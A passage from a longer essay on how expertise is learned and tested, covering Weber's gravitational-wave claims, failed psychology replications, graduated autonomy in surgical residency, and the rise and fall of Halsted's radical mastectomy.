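Collins is right that no single check could force Weber to give in, because a determined defender can always question the check. But physicists can often test the defence too. In 1970 Weber suggested that a bar might contain stored energy that a gravitational wave would release, which would make it more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues spent two months feeding their own detector pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable. Weber also argued that the waves might come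 in longer pulses than his critics expected, but Drever had looked for those too and found none. Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp made their experiment as similar to Weber's as they could and still saw nothing. Weber could have gone on inventing explanations, but each of these results left him fewer plausible ones.

Franklin also thinks Collins chose an unusual case. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that in most physics experiments it is clear whether the calibration signal is a good substitute for the real one. If so, the regress is rarely as hard to escape as it was for Weber and his critics.

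Events after 1975 fit Collins's account better. In 1976 Weber answered the accusation that he had tuned his thresholds by publishing data in which his effect persisted across a wide range of them, from about two to more than four standard deviations above chance. Franklin found that nobody published a reply, and concluded that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Trust had kept the Glasgow physicists working through a year of failures, but few people trusted Weber enough to examine his new evidence. They were still right that he had not detected gravitational waves. Far more sensitive detectors first registered the waves in 2015, and those were much too weak for Weber's bars to detect.

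Other physicists modelled nearly all the detectors of the following decade on Weber's aluminium bar, including some whose results contradicted his. They could learn from his skill as a builder without accepting his reading of the data, because they could check it with their own detectors.

### Failed replications in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar circle in the 2010s, when large projects repeated published experiments and often failed to find the reported effects. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, published in 2015, reproduced only 36 of 97 findings. Some defenders of the original studies said that the replicators lacked the expertise to run the experiments properly. This is a fair suspicion, given how much the physicists left out of their papers. But if the only proof of expertise is finding the effect, no failure can count against the effect.

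*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether help from the original authors makes a difference to a replication. It repeated a classic experiment from terror management theory, which holds that people have psychological defences against the knowledge that they will die. In the original 1994 study, Americans who had thought about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

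The project recruited 21 laboratories across the United States and randomly assigned half to design their own replication from the published description, without expert advice. The rest followed a procedure based on long exchanges with several of the original authors, including informal tips. Neither group found the effect. The final analysis covered 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. Thinking about death shifted their preferences by 0.07 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

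In their account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff called this in many respects "the worst possible outcome". They wanted to know whether expertise helps, but experts can't help anyone find an effect that doesn't exist.

The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, a time when at least one original author had said they would not run the study. In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (an author of the 1994 study) argued that the project's analysis had departed from its preregistered plan. As they read the plan, each laboratory needed at least 40 participants in each condition. They found a significant effect when they included only the laboratories that met this requirement.

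Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, thought several readings of the plan were defensible, so they reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules for excluding participants and laboratories. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The evidence pointed against the effect under 43 combinations. Under the other two, the data were only 1.5 and 1.7 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

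The rules that Chatard and his colleagues preferred left between 225 and 699 participants from seven laboratories, all of which had followed the original authors' advice. Hoogeveen and her colleagues found that this was too little data to support either side. It therefore remains possible that the effect appears only under expert guidance, but Many Labs 4 provides no good evidence that it does. A separate attempt with 101 people in Norway, described in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, didn't find the effect either.

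In *Registered Replication Report* (2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries confirmed a related claim, that reminders of death can bring death-related thoughts to mind. The result supports one part of terror management theory, but not its claim that such thoughts make people defend their culture.

### Expert review and ten failed studies

Many Labs 4 depended on a single finding. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) took ten studies from the Reproducibility Project whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication before anyone collected data. Only one of those ten replications had found a significant effect. In a 2016 critique, Gilbert and colleagues had suggested that unresolved problems of this kind were a likely reason for the failures.

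For each study, the new project ran both the criticised design and a revised one. Experts, often the original researchers, reviewed the revised design before data collection and asked for changes until the journal's editor accepted it. In one study, the original researchers had worried that online workers would be distracted and not care about the scenarios, so the revised version used students at elite universities. The project involved 13,955 participants at 59 sites.

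Expert review made almost no difference on average. Ebersole and colleagues expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the criticised designs and 0.05 with the revised ones. Two of the revised designs and none of the criticised ones gave a significant result, but those two effects were 76% and 67% smaller than in the original papers.

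The revised design did clearly better than the criticised one in only one of those two studies, which concerned people's willingness to make up after a conflict. In the criticised version, participants imagined an employee who had taken leave for a honeymoon. The revised version described a student whose roommate wanted them to move out, a story the researchers had developed in a pilot study with undergraduates. The improvement may be a real benefit of expertise, but one such difference among ten studies could also be chance. In a study of racial attitudes, the revised design did worse than the criticised one and gave an effect in the wrong direction.

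Psychologists were also poor at predicting which replications would succeed. Thirty-one of them traded contracts that paid out if an effect replicated. The correlation between final prices and outcomes was only 0.07, compared with an average of 0.58 in earlier markets of this kind. This market had fewer traders than most, and so few replications succeeded that there was little variation to predict.

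The choice of studies limits how far these results extend. Nearly all the findings had already failed to replicate once, and if they were false, no expert could have made them replicate. Hans IJzerman, a co-author, made this point in the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020), a press release about the project. He suggested testing expertise on findings that are known to replicate but need complex methods. The sapphire measurement would qualify, and expertise clearly mattered there. Ebersole and colleagues add that competent psychologists had designed the criticised versions with care, so the project never compared expertise with a lack of it. Still, these were among the studies where expert advice had the best chance of explaining the failure, and following the advice did not reproduce the effects.

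### Agreeing in advance what failure looks like

Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, gives most weight to replications that the original researchers helped design and accepted as the best available test. One such project tested the claim that people respond faster to a sentence when their hand moves in the direction it describes. The original researchers and the replicators agreed beforehand that a difference of less than 50 milliseconds would be inconsistent with the theory. They then tested more than 1,200 people, and the differences were close to zero. Lakens, who had built on the original finding in his early research, took part in the replication.

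An agreement like this offers a way out of the experimenters' regress, because the experts say what would count against their theory before they know the result. They can still revise the theory afterwards, but they will find it much harder to say that the replicators did the experiment badly.

The original studies gave the psychologists who ran them poor feedback. Ebersole and colleagues calculate that if the true effects were as small as the revised designs suggest, the original studies would on average have had only a 22% chance of detecting them, excluding effects that went in the wrong direction. A psychologist who ran such studies for years would occasionally see the expected result, and could easily think good technique had made the difference.

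A student in that psychologist's laboratory might learn to write scenarios that participants find believable and, like a student of the typhoid doctor, also acquire unwarranted confidence. To separate the skill from the confidence, the student needs a test whose result the teacher does not control, rather than more time with the teacher. The Glasgow physicists were as sure of Checkhov in January 1999, when they had no results to support him, as they were in June, when a crystal grown in America rang for as long as he had said it should.

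## Surgical residency: earning independence in stages

A beginner could switch on a TEA laser to see whether it worked, because a failure wasted only some time and money. A surgical trainee's mistakes can harm a patient, yet within a few years the trainee has to be fit to operate unsupervised. Surgeons deal with this through graduated responsibility, giving trainees more independence as their observed performance improves. In the United States, the trainee is a resident, a qualified doctor in specialist training, and the senior surgeon responsible for the patient is the attending. General surgeons spend five years as residents.

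### Halsted's pyramid

Before the 1880s, Americans usually learned surgery by working under a practising surgeon, with no set length of training and no common standard. William Halsted, whom Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore recruited in 1886, replaced this with a programme based on what he had seen in Germany and Austria. *The Churchill “Rectangular” Residency Program Transformed Surgical Education* (Delman and Lovasik, 2026) describes it as a steep pyramid. Eight interns began each year, four continued to the next year, and one eventually became chief resident, staying until Halsted judged him ready to practise alone. Juniors learned mostly from the resident above them and took on more responsibility as they advanced.

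Johns Hopkins Medicine credits Halsted with the principle that training should take a set period, although his own residents had no finishing date. His other two principles, a steady increase in responsibility and a final period of independent work, describe his programme better. His addiction to cocaine and later to morphine may also have been a reason he gave residents so much responsibility. He once stayed away for five or six months. Able residents kept the service running and may have helped him hide the addiction.

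Of William Halsted's 17 chief residents, 11 founded similar programmes elsewhere. This may owe as much to his choice of people as to his teaching, since he kept only one intern in eight. His pyramid system also sent most trainees away with only part of the training. Edward Churchill of Massachusetts General Hospital said in 1940 that "half a surgical training is about as useful as half a billiard ball." Churchill's "rectangular" programme took four residents a year and trained all of them for five years, and hospitals across the country adopted the plan after the Second World War.

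### One resident, four levels of help

General surgeons often remove the gallbladder, a small sac under the liver that stores bile. They usually work through a few small cuts, with a camera and long instruments. The surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. Cutting the main bile duct by mistake is dangerous, so surgeons clear away the surrounding tissue until they can see that only the cystic duct and the artery run into the gallbladder. They call this the critical view of safety, and try not to cut either structure until they have it.

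Many attendings describe a resident's progress with the Zwisch scale, named after the thoracic surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger. George (2017), in *The Language of Progressive Autonomy*, sets out its four levels, which depend on how much help the attending gives during the critical part of the operation. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies American surgeons, lists what a resident can usually do at four matching stages in its guide *General Surgery Entrustable Professional Activities with Milestone Mapping*. An imaginary resident might go through these stages as follows.

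At a resident's first gallbladder operation, the attending does most of the critical part and explains each step. This stage is called "show and tell". The resident helps to open and close, and holds the camera, which the attending often has to remind her to re-centre. She can describe the critical view of safety but can't produce it herself.

Later she does more of the cutting herself, with "active help". The attending still leads by holding the tissue to expose the right layer, pointing out the anatomy and telling her what comes next. She can find the layer between the gallbladder and the liver but tends to drift out of it, and the attending steers her back.

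At the "passive help" stage, the resident and the attending have swapped roles. She sets up each step, and the attending follows her lead as a capable assistant would, commenting mainly on refinements to her technique and on safety. She gets the critical view without help when the anatomy is ordinary. If she finds an unusual duct among scar tissue, she can identify it but needs help adapting the operation.

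At the "supervision only" stage, the attending gives no advice during most of the critical part of the operation unless the resident asks for it. The resident can work with a less experienced assistant, recover from most of her own errors and recognise when to ask for help. When inflammation hides the duct, she can change the plan, for instance by removing only part of the gallbladder or switching to open surgery through a larger cut.

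Much of the difference between the last two levels is judgment, since a resident at the third can already do a routine operation well. The Board's documents differ slightly on when a resident should show this judgment. According to the guide, a resident at the third level should recognise that the plan has to change, and one at the fourth should devise the new plan and carry it out. The American Board of Surgery's *Frequently Asked Questions about EPAs* (2023) mentions recognising the need for change only at the fourth level.

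George, a surgeon himself, uses the scale in his conversations with residents. Before an operation, he and the resident agree on how much help she should expect, which may vary between parts of the operation. If she needs more, he tells her that he is temporarily dropping a level and explains why. Afterwards they discuss what she would have to improve to move up. He admits that he often finds it hard to give up control, and says that having a target level in mind helps him hold back.

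### What the attending watches

Attendings consider more than technical skill when deciding how much to let a resident do. *Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education* (Ealing, Whereat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 studies, most based on interviews or focus groups, with a total of 1,592 surgeons and trainees. Surgeons gave more freedom to residents who came prepared, took instruction well and seemed confident, but they supervised those who seemed overconfident more closely. One trainee got to do far more after she began saying aloud everything she was doing. An attending who hears the plan can correct it before the resident acts on it, rather than having to guess it from the movement of the instrument.

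Attendings vary in how much difficulty they will tolerate before taking over. One surgeon in the review took the case away after "just any wrong move". Trainees said they learned more from surgeons who let them struggle while it was still safe, which surgeons could do if they trusted themselves to correct any mistakes. One had grown more comfortable over the years from knowing how to get residents "out of more and more trouble." Financial incentives can discourage this, because teaching slows an operation down and some surgeons earn a bonus for doing more operations. Trust may also depend on things other than skill. One surgeon admitted to a bias towards seeing male residents as overconfident and female residents as underconfident.

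Video recordings suggest that takeovers are less orderly than the Zwisch scale implies. Godfrey, Rosser and colleagues (2021), in *Instructional methods of attendings as exhibited during intraoperative takeovers*, filmed 25 hernia repairs by two fifth-year residents under five attendings. An attending took over at some point in 72% of the repairs, most often because the resident was struggling to make progress, and sometimes because the anatomy was unclear or the attending wanted to teach a particular skill. The frequency of takeovers varied by attending but was unrelated to the difficulty of the case or the resident's technical skill, and it did not decline over the two-month rotation. The study had little chance of detecting an effect of skill, because it included only two residents, both near the end of training. But it shows that a takeover is weak evidence that a resident did badly.

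### Putting trust on record

An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a part of a surgeon's ordinary work that a supervisor can hand over once the resident has shown she can do it. The American Board of Surgery introduced 18 of them for general surgery in July 2023. One is managing gallbladder disease, which covers the decisions before the operation, the operation itself and the care afterwards.

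After watching the resident, the attending opens a phone app and picks one of four levels, from "limited participation" to "practice ready". This takes a minute or two, and the attending can dictate comments. The levels resemble those of the Zwisch scale, which attendings use to record how much help the resident has just had, but the American Board of Surgery asks how far the attending would trust her next time. An attending who took over to demonstrate a stitch could still report that the resident needs little supervision.

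Every six months a committee in each programme reviews the ratings, none of which is decisive alone, and records its own decision about each activity on a worksheet from the American Board of Surgery. The Board recommends at least two ratings a week, or about 500 over five years, but residents have received far fewer. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) reports 134,894 ratings from 349 programmes in the first year, but residents made many of these themselves, and the average resident received about nine from faculty. Faculty also rated what they saw most often. Gallbladder disease received 10,770 ratings and severe pancreatitis 131, so a committee has less evidence of how a resident handles pancreatitis, the rarer and more dangerous condition.

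The ratings rise with training. In *The Path to Independence*, Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of ratings for 9,966 residents. By the third year, just over half of residents with more than one rating averaged "indirect supervision" or better for gallbladder operations. For inguinal hernias, the share first exceeded half in the fourth year, when it reached 81%. Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that programmes could use such figures to notice early when a resident is falling behind.

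The American Board of Surgery has not yet decided how well residents must perform. According to its *EPAs for General Surgery*, residents will have to submit their record when they apply for the Board's qualifying exam in 2028, and from 2029 the record must include at least one rating for every phase of every activity. The Board will begin setting standards in February 2027 and may require particular levels from 2030.

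### How ready residents are

Surgeons have disagreed for years about whether new graduates can operate alone. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2013 survey of directors of fellowships, the further training that many surgeons do after residency. Of these directors, 43% said that incoming fellows could not safely work alone for half an hour on a basic operation, such as removing a gallbladder. In another survey, 90% of younger surgeons said they had been ready for practice, while older surgeons thought that more than half of their younger colleagues were not.

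Better evidence came in 2017 from 14 residency programmes, where 444 attendings rated 536 residents immediately after operating with them, across 10,130 procedures. On the core procedures that every general surgeon should be able to do, attendings rated 12.3% of performances "practice ready" or better in the first year of training and 77.1% in the last. Across all procedures, residents had meaningful autonomy (passive help or supervision only) in 15.1% of cases in the first year and 65.7% in the last.

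According to a statistical model, a typical resident in the last week of training had a 90.5% chance of being rated competent on an average core procedure, but a less than 80% chance on the more difficult ones. In a third of ratings from the final six months for five common operations, including gallbladder removal, attendings reported that they had only supervised. Residents were therefore usually still getting more help with these operations than they would soon have, though this doesn't prove that they needed it.

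Attendings mostly seem to give residents autonomy that matches their performance. *Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance* (2018) draws on 8,798 assessments. In 80% of them, the resident either had meaningful autonomy and performed at a practice-ready level, or had no meaningful autonomy and performed below that level. In most of the rest, the resident had autonomy but was not yet practice ready, as one would expect if residents are to learn from leading. Ten of the 429 surgeons never gave a resident meaningful autonomy.

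The paper concludes that attendings mainly consider performance. The data can't quite establish this, because the same attending gave both ratings, and a resident can hardly look ready to operate alone while someone else leads her through the operation. The ratings would partly agree even if attendings decided how much to help from habit, as the recordings of hernia repairs suggest some do.

The gap is larger for harder operations. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, examined 1,694 ratings of final-year ("chief") residents at 95 programmes between 2015 and 2025. The operations were bariatric (stomach surgery for weight loss) or foregut (here, repairs around the lower oesophagus and upper stomach). Attendings rated the resident competent in 40.7% of the bariatric cases and 32.4% of the foregut ones. Residents had meaningful autonomy in 50.7% and 38.2%,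 respectively. They judged themselves more harshly than their attendings did, rating their own performance competent in about a fifth of all cases.

These aren't core operations, and many surgeons who do them take a fellowship first, so the figures don't show that residency failed. The figures may also be skewed, because programmes chose whether to use the app, and residents and attendings chose which operations to rate. Residents may have avoided asking for ratings on bad days, while some programmes may have demanded extra ratings for struggling residents. Dann and colleagues can't tell which effect was larger. Half the residents had two ratings or fewer, too few to judge whether any one of them was ready.

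About a third of the variation in ratings was associated with the programme, while the difficulty of the case made no measurable difference. Some programmes may teach these operations much better than others. Attendings may also be stricter in some programmes, a possibility that remains open because nobody checked whether a performance rated competent in one hospital would have been rated competent in another.

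### Whether patients pay for it

Ratings depend on an attending's opinion, so it matters whether patients do as well when a resident operates alone. Kumar, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, studied ten years of heart operations at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, England, where attendings are called consultants. Residents led 5,124 operations. In most of these, a consultant was scrubbed (washed and gowned to operate) and assisted from the start. Residents began 917 without a scrubbed consultant, typically after at least six years of cardiac training and more than 150 operations under direct supervision.

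In 114 of those 917 operations, about one in eight, a consultant joined partway through because of complications or to speed up the operation. Residents finished the other 803 alone. Kumar and colleagues paired each patient from these 803 operations with a consultant's patient of similar age, health and surgical risk. Six of the residents' patients died in hospital, compared with 12 of the consultants', and survival over the following years was almost the same.

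Without matching, the comparison would have favored the residents, because hospitals give them safer cases. Before matching, only 0.7% of residents' patients had had heart surgery before, compared with 7.6% of consultants' patients. Matching removed most such differences, but consultants still did more operations that combined a bypass with a valve repair or replacement, and more operations on several valves at once.

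Leaving out the 114 rescued operations may matter more. In these, residents had run into trouble or slowed down, so excluding them improves the residents' record. A hospital deciding whether to let residents start operations alone would want to count every operation they started, whoever finished it. There were also few deaths, and the confidence interval runs from an 81% reduction in the odds of death to a 33% increase. That is too wide to rule out a clinically important difference, although Kumar and colleagues believe it does.

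The study does support the narrower claim that senior residents whom consultants know well can safely complete operations that consultants have chosen for them, with a consultant on call. Results were similar for gallbladder operations. In 3,263 matched pairs, residents took four minutes longer on average when their attending had not scrubbed in, and about 5% of patients had complications whether or not the attending had scrubbed in.

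### Training or selection

If residency passes on skill, graduates of better programmes should have healthier patients years later. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes a test of this in obstetrics, where American residents train for four years and learn to operate. Asch and his colleagues used hospital records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. They traced the 4,124 obstetricians who handled these deliveries to 107 residency programmes and compared how often mothers had major complications such as haemorrhage, infection or a serious tear.

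Researchers ranked obstetric residency programmes by their graduates' rates of major complications, adjusting for the mother's health and insurance, the doctor's experience and other differences. Women had major complications in 10.3% of deliveries by graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% of those by graduates of the worst fifth. That is about one extra case for every 30 deliveries.

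Some gap would have appeared by chance, because the researchers sorted the programmes by the same outcome they then compared. But programmes that did well on one complication tended to do well on the others, which would be unlikely if the ranking were mostly noise.

Selection is the harder problem, as it was with Halsted's 11 founders. Good programmes attract good applicants, who might have become good obstetricians anywhere. Asch and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of training from applicants' existing ability by using scores from the medical licensing exams, which doctors usually take near the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the obstetricians, and adjusting for the scores barely changed the ranking of programmes.

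This counts against the explanation that the best programmes simply recruited people who did well in exams. If they had, and exam results predicted fewer complications, the gap should have shrunk. But Asch accepts that the exams may not measure clinical ability. Programme directors who interview applicants and read their references may select for steady hands or good sense, which written exams don't measure. Graduates of strong programmes may also find jobs in better-staffed hospitals, and the adjustments covered only some differences between hospitals.

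The result is therefore good evidence that doctors from different programmes differ in ways that matter to patients, but only suggestive evidence that the programmes caused the differences. To find out whether they did, someone would have to assign residents to programmes at random. Asch points out that a patient choosing an obstetrician needn't care which explanation is right. It matters to anyone hoping to copy a programme's teaching, because the teaching will help less than expected if the programme mainly succeeded by choosing better residents.

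### Errors that surgeons forgive

Residents also learn from mistakes, including other people's. At morbidity and mortality conferences, surgeons discuss recent deaths and complications, and whoever presents a case has to answer questions about it in front of colleagues. In the 1970s the sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months with a surgical training programme studying how surgeons dealt with error, and he published his observations in *Forgive and Remember* (1979).

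Bosk distinguished four kinds of error, according to an essay published by the Association for Academic Surgery. They include technical errors, which are failures of skill such as a poorly placed stitch, and errors of judgment, which are wrong choices of treatment. Surgeons expect both, discuss them at the conference and usually treat them as the attending's responsibility, so a resident can learn from them without taking the full blame. A third kind, the normative error, is a breach of duty, such as sleeping through a pager or not telling a senior colleague that a patient is getting worse. Surgeons take this far more seriously because it suggests the resident has put something else before the patient.

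Graduated responsibility gives attendings a further reason to treat concealment more seriously than technical error. An attending who has left the room can protect the patient from a resident's technical mistakes only if the resident calls. A resident who reports such a mistake needs more practice, and the attending can stay closer next time, but hiding it removes the safeguard that made it reasonable to leave her unsupervised.

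Bosk's fourth kind, the quasi-normative error, is breaking one attending's personal rule. The essay describes its author's training under two thoracic surgeons who each insisted on their own way of stitching a chest tube in place, rejected the other's, and checked the stitch later in clinic. The trauma surgeons in the same hospital didn't mind how residents did it. A resident taught by only one of the thoracic surgeons might have taken the stitch for essential knowledge, as some laser builders did with precisely machined electrodes. Learning both methods showed that at least one of the rules was unnecessary. The essay recommends that surgeons try several teachers' habits and later keep those that work.

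In the literary magazine VQR, the surgeon Pauline Chen describes presenting a patient's death when she was a second-year resident. The patient, sedated after surgery for oesophageal cancer, had worked an arm loose and pulled out his breathing tube. His throat was so swollen that she had to cut an airway in his neck, and she could not restart his heart. The following week she dreamed that she had loosened his restraints herself, so vividly that she no longer knew whether she had.

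The surgeons at the conference questioned Chen in growing detail, until the chief asked how she accounted for the death. She had no answer. The chief had already interviewed the nurses and doctors and visited the room, a corner of a temporary intensive care unit, and he concluded that nobody could have watched a patient properly there. Another surgeon then described a similar problem with her own patient in the same room. Nobody would have found this explanation from Chen's memory or her sense of guilt.

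Chen writes that such meetings more often end by holding the attending responsible. This has been changing. In *Improving surgery*, Russell (2021) reports that his department's conference now focuses less on individuals and more on faults in the system of care, and treats the surgeon more as a member of the crew than as its captain.

Bosk's account reveals a weakness in the conference as a way of teaching judgment. Surgeons call a choice of treatment an error of judgment when the patient does badly. But a patient can die after a sound choice, and the conference may never discuss a reckless one that turned out well. Residents who learn only from cases that went wrong may come to avoid a treatment that failed once through bad luck, the "hot stove" effect that Hogarth and his colleagues described.

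### Surgery and the six conditions

The most important feature of surgical training is that the teacher can step in before an error does harm. The attending can watch the same screen as the resident and take the instrument before the resident cuts the wrong duct. This works because the attending is better at the operation and can usually see trouble coming.

Surgeons also agree on what counts as success in much of their work. For example, the attending, the resident and the patient all want the gallbladder removed without injury to the bile duct. These criteria are less useful for judging whether the patient needed the operation, or one so extensive, which is partly why radical mastectomy remained in use for decades.

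Residents get feedback on their operations at different speeds. Bleeding appears at once and a bile leak may take days, but a hernia can return years later, after the resident has moved to another hospital. The attending's rating in the app arrives within minutes and can fill some of the gap, though it reflects the attending's opinion rather than the patient's outcome.

Certification is some evidence, beyond reputation, that a teacher has mastered the work, and hospital records can provide more. In the obstetric data, fully trained doctors still differed widely in how their patients fared, which suggests that a certificate leaves out a lot about a doctor's skill.

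Residents work with attendings for years, but often not with the same one. Kumar and colleagues say that residents now spend less unbroken time with their mentors, which weakens the trust that once allowed them to operate alone. Moving between attendings helps a resident tell knowledge from habit, but gives each attending less chance to learn what the resident can safely do. The Board hopes its ratings will help by letting an attending look up how far others have trusted a resident.

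The task is fairly stable too. Bile ducts vary between patients but don't change from one decade to the next, so attendings can still use what they learned as residents. Their instruments may have changed completely, though, and with robotic surgery they may no longer stand beside the resident at the operating table.

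## Where surgical apprenticeship failed: radical mastectomy and robotic surgery

William Halsted, who built the residency at Johns Hopkins, also gave American surgeons the radical mastectomy, a breast cancer operation they performed for about 75 years. By the end of that period, it was removing far more tissue than many patients needed to lose. Attendings who later operated with robots had sound skills to teach, but the robots left many residents with too little practice to learn them.

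### The theory behind radical mastectomy

Halsted's radical mastectomy removed the breast, the skin over it, the chest muscle underneath and the lymph nodes in the armpit. *The Changing Face of Mastectomy* describes the theory of how cancer spreads on which the operation rested. In this theory, a tumour first grows outward into neighbouring tissue, then sends cells along the lymph ducts to the nearest nodes, which trap them for a while. Cells travel through the blood to distant organs only later, so a surgeon who cuts early and widely enough can remove the whole disease. Montini and Graham's *Entrenched practices and other biases* (2015) reports that Halsted also believed cutting through a tumour could release cancer cells or carry them into healthy tissue on the knife. He therefore took everything out in one piece.

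Halsted's patients often came to him with tumours up to five inches across that bled, became infected and caused great pain. American doctors usually thought such women doomed and prescribed ointments, according to The Scientist. Halsted's 1894 paper, *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast*, covered 50 operations, according to an Arizona State University summary. The cancer came back at the site of the operation in three women and elsewhere in the region in eight more. He had done 76 such operations, counting 26 incomplete ones, and no patient had died from the surgery. Whether or not it lengthened survival, the operation usually stopped the tumour from growing back in the chest, which mattered a great deal to a woman with an open, bleeding tumour.

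After Halsted's radical mastectomy, some of his patients could no longer lift an arm high enough to do their hair. Halsted thought this trivial compared with death, and added that women with an average age of 55 were no longer very active members of society. The operation also left many later patients with a stiff shoulder and a permanently swollen arm.

### How the operation passed between generations

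Halsted insisted on the same operation, exactly as he had defined it, for every patient, while other surgeons of the time decided case by case how much to remove. He warned that nobody could do it properly after only two or three attempts, and advised surgeons to practise on cadavers first.

Residency is well suited to teaching a hard, standardised operation, because the attending can correct any departure from the standard. Halsted's former chief residents trained others in their own programmes. Cushman Haagensen, a second-generation pupil, refined the operation and influenced surgeons around the world, according to *Retrospective Comparison of Non-Skin-Sparing Mastectomy and Skin-Sparing Mastectomy*. In the United States, the number of radical mastectomies rose every year until 1968.

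Montini and Graham argue that surgeons lost some of their clinical judgment because the routine gave them one response to every form of breast cancer. Since surgeons who followed Halsted's rule removed the chest muscles in every case, they and their residents also had nothing to compare the operation with. If a hospital's surgeons had spared the muscles in some women, their residents might have noticed that these women lived about as long as the others.

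### What surgeons could learn from their own patients

After a radical mastectomy, a surgeon found out about bleeding within hours, about a badly healed wound within weeks, and over the next few years about whether the tumour had come back in the scar. Residents who improved by these measures were getting better at the operation, but none of the measures could show whether the patient needed it.

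The woman in Halsted's first case, whom he called L.S., died of cancer in her other breast less than two years after the operation, but he stressed how well his method prevented the disease from returning at the original site.

Survival was much harder to learn about. Bernard Fisher and his colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery*, recalled that as late as 1971 many people believed a woman who had lived five years without disease was probably cured. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports on women the team later followed whose lymph nodes had seemed healthy at surgery. About a third of their relapses, deaths and other bad outcomes came after five years, and 15% after ten. By then a resident who had helped with the operation would usually have left the hospital.

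Even with complete records, a surgeon could not have told whether a patient survived because of the operation or would have lived anyway. Surgeons needed a control group of similar women who had had less surgery.

Almost half of the early patients died of cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body, according to *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer*. Rather than doubt the theory, surgeons blamed such deaths on operating too late or removing too little. This reasoning let them fit any outcome to the theory and treat failure as a reason for more surgery. Halsted proposed extending the operation to the area above the collarbone and the neck. In an early series of 40 women whose cancer had reached the nodes of the neck, three survived.

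### The trials that tested it

Some surgeons had begun to try smaller operations. In 1941 McWhirter, in Scotland, began removing only the breast and treating the rest of the area with radiation. The American surgeon George Crile Jr. followed his example and published his first results in 1961. Their patients did well, but the women who had smaller operations may have been less ill to begin with.

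In 1971 Fisher, a professor of surgery at the University of Pittsburgh, began a trial that dealt with this objection by assigning women to treatments at random. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP) ran the trial, known as B-04. It included 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed free of cancer on examination. They had either a radical mastectomy, a total mastectomy (removal of the breast but not the muscles or nodes) followed by radiation, or a total mastectomy alone. In the last group, surgeons removed the nodes later only if cancer appeared there. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed cancerous, had either a radical mastectomy or a total mastectomy with radiation.

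In *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002), Fisher and his colleagues compared death rates using hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference. Among women with apparently healthy nodes, the ratio for total mastectomy alone against radical mastectomy was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). With radiation it was 1.08, and among women with apparently cancerous nodes it was 1.06. No difference was statistically significant, although the trial could not exclude a difference of a few percentage points in survival.

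The women who had only a total mastectomy provided the most direct test of Halsted's theory. Some of them had undetected cancer in their lymph nodes, which their surgeons left in place. If cancer normally stayed in the nodes for a time before spreading further, many of these women should have died when a radical mastectomy would have saved them. Fisher and his colleagues found no significant sign of these extra deaths.

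Their next trial, B-06, began in 1976 and tested whether women needed to lose the breast. It compared total mastectomy, lumpectomy alone, and lumpectomy with radiation. Lumpectomy removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) reports that after 20 years, cancer had come back in the same breast in 39.2% of women who had a lumpectomy alone and 14.3% of those who also had radiation. Overall survival among the 1,851 women did not differ significantly between the three treatments. Compared with total mastectomy, the hazard ratio for death was 1.05 after lumpectomy alone and 0.97 after lumpectomy with radiation.

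These figures explain how generations of capable surgeons could have misread their own results. They had correctly seen that wider surgery reduced local recurrence, and took this as evidence that it saved lives. In B-06, the groups differed greatly in local recurrence but hardly at all in survival. Recurrence still mattered, because a woman whose cancer came back needed more treatment, and radiation may have slightly reduced deaths from breast cancer itself.

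An independent trial in Milan directly compared Halsted's operation with breast-conserving surgery and radiation in 701 women with tumours no larger than two centimetres. The review *Breast Cancer Surgery* (2026) reports that long-term survival was equivalent in that trial too. Fisher's explanation was that breast cancer has often spread through the body before anyone finds it, so more surgery on the chest can't prevent the deaths that follow. The trials don't settle whether Halsted should have done less in 1890, when he had no radiotherapy to offer and many tumours were very large.

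### Why surgeons were slow to give it up

Radical mastectomies in the United States began to decline after 1968, before B-04 enrolled its first patient, so the trial can't have started the decline. Some evidence for smaller operations had existed for years by then. Montini and Graham think that evidence played a part, but that money, professional standing and pressure from patients mattered too.

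Surgeons had established themselves as the specialists who could treat breast cancer, while other doctors could offer only comfort. A study at a Long Island hospital in 1986 found that surgeons earned more from a mastectomy than from a lumpectomy, whereas the hospital and its radiotherapists gained from lumpectomies. Surgeons also did the biopsy, so they were usually the first specialists to advise a patient. In the 1970s and 1980s, women's health activists encouraged patients to consult other specialists and look for surgeons who would consider a smaller operation. Many surgeons changed first to a modified radical mastectomy, which spares the chest muscles. They found it familiar, which made the old operation easier to abandon.

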